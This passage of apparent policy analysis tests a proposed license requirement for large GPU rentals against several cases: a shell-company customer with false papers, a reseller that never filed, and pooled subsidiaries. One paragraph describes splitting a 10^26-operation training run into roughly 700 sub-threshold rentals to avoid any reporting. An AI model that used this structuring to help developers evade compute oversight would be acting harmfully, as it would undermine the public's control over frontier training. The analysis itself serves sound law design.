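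Assuming the chips are H100s, the weather rental comes to 144,000 GPU-hours, so the operator needs a license. The operator could instead reduce the rental to 138 chips for the month and supply them without a license. An operator that ignored the limit would face a maximum of 5 years in prison, compared with 20 under a copy of section 2339B. The cloud firm that runs the hospital chatbot also needs a license, but the service can continue while the agency decides. The agency could make the license conditional on the developer opening its job records, which would show whether the developer was moving its own chips to forbidden training.

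The operator that rented to the shell company only checked for a name on a list. Because it did not identify the firm's owners, it owes up to $4.32 million on a $1.44 million rental. If it had asked who they were, and the finance director had shown it convincing false papers, it would owe nothing. That is probably the right outcome, although the run would still go ahead.

The clause adds most in the case of the careless reseller, which never filed anything. If the agency's published list of warning signs included new customers that refuse to describe their work, the reseller ignored one of those too. Prosecutors could seek a fine without proving what the reseller believed about the customer, and a prison sentence if it knew about the duty to ask and decided not to ask.

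The pooled rentals are a harder case. Each operator supplies 720,000 GPU-hours a month and has to file a report, so the agency might notice that 100 subsidiaries share one owner and together rent 72 million GPU-hours a month. The operators would have committed no crime, but the agency could order them to stop. The developer could then rent 46 chips from each of about 700 operators for 90 days. None of those rentals would exceed the limit, so nobody would file a report, and the chips could together perform 10^26 operations if the developer could make so many small groups of them work together efficiently.

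Lowering the limit to 16 chips, as in the MIRI draft, would raise the number of rentals needed to about 2,000. It would also require identity checks and government filings for thousands of ordinary customers, including many university laboratories. Congress might still need a much lower limit if it banned some reinforcement learning as well as the largest runs, because a run the size of Qwen-CUA, at 61,440 GPU-hours, fits easily within the limit in this clause.
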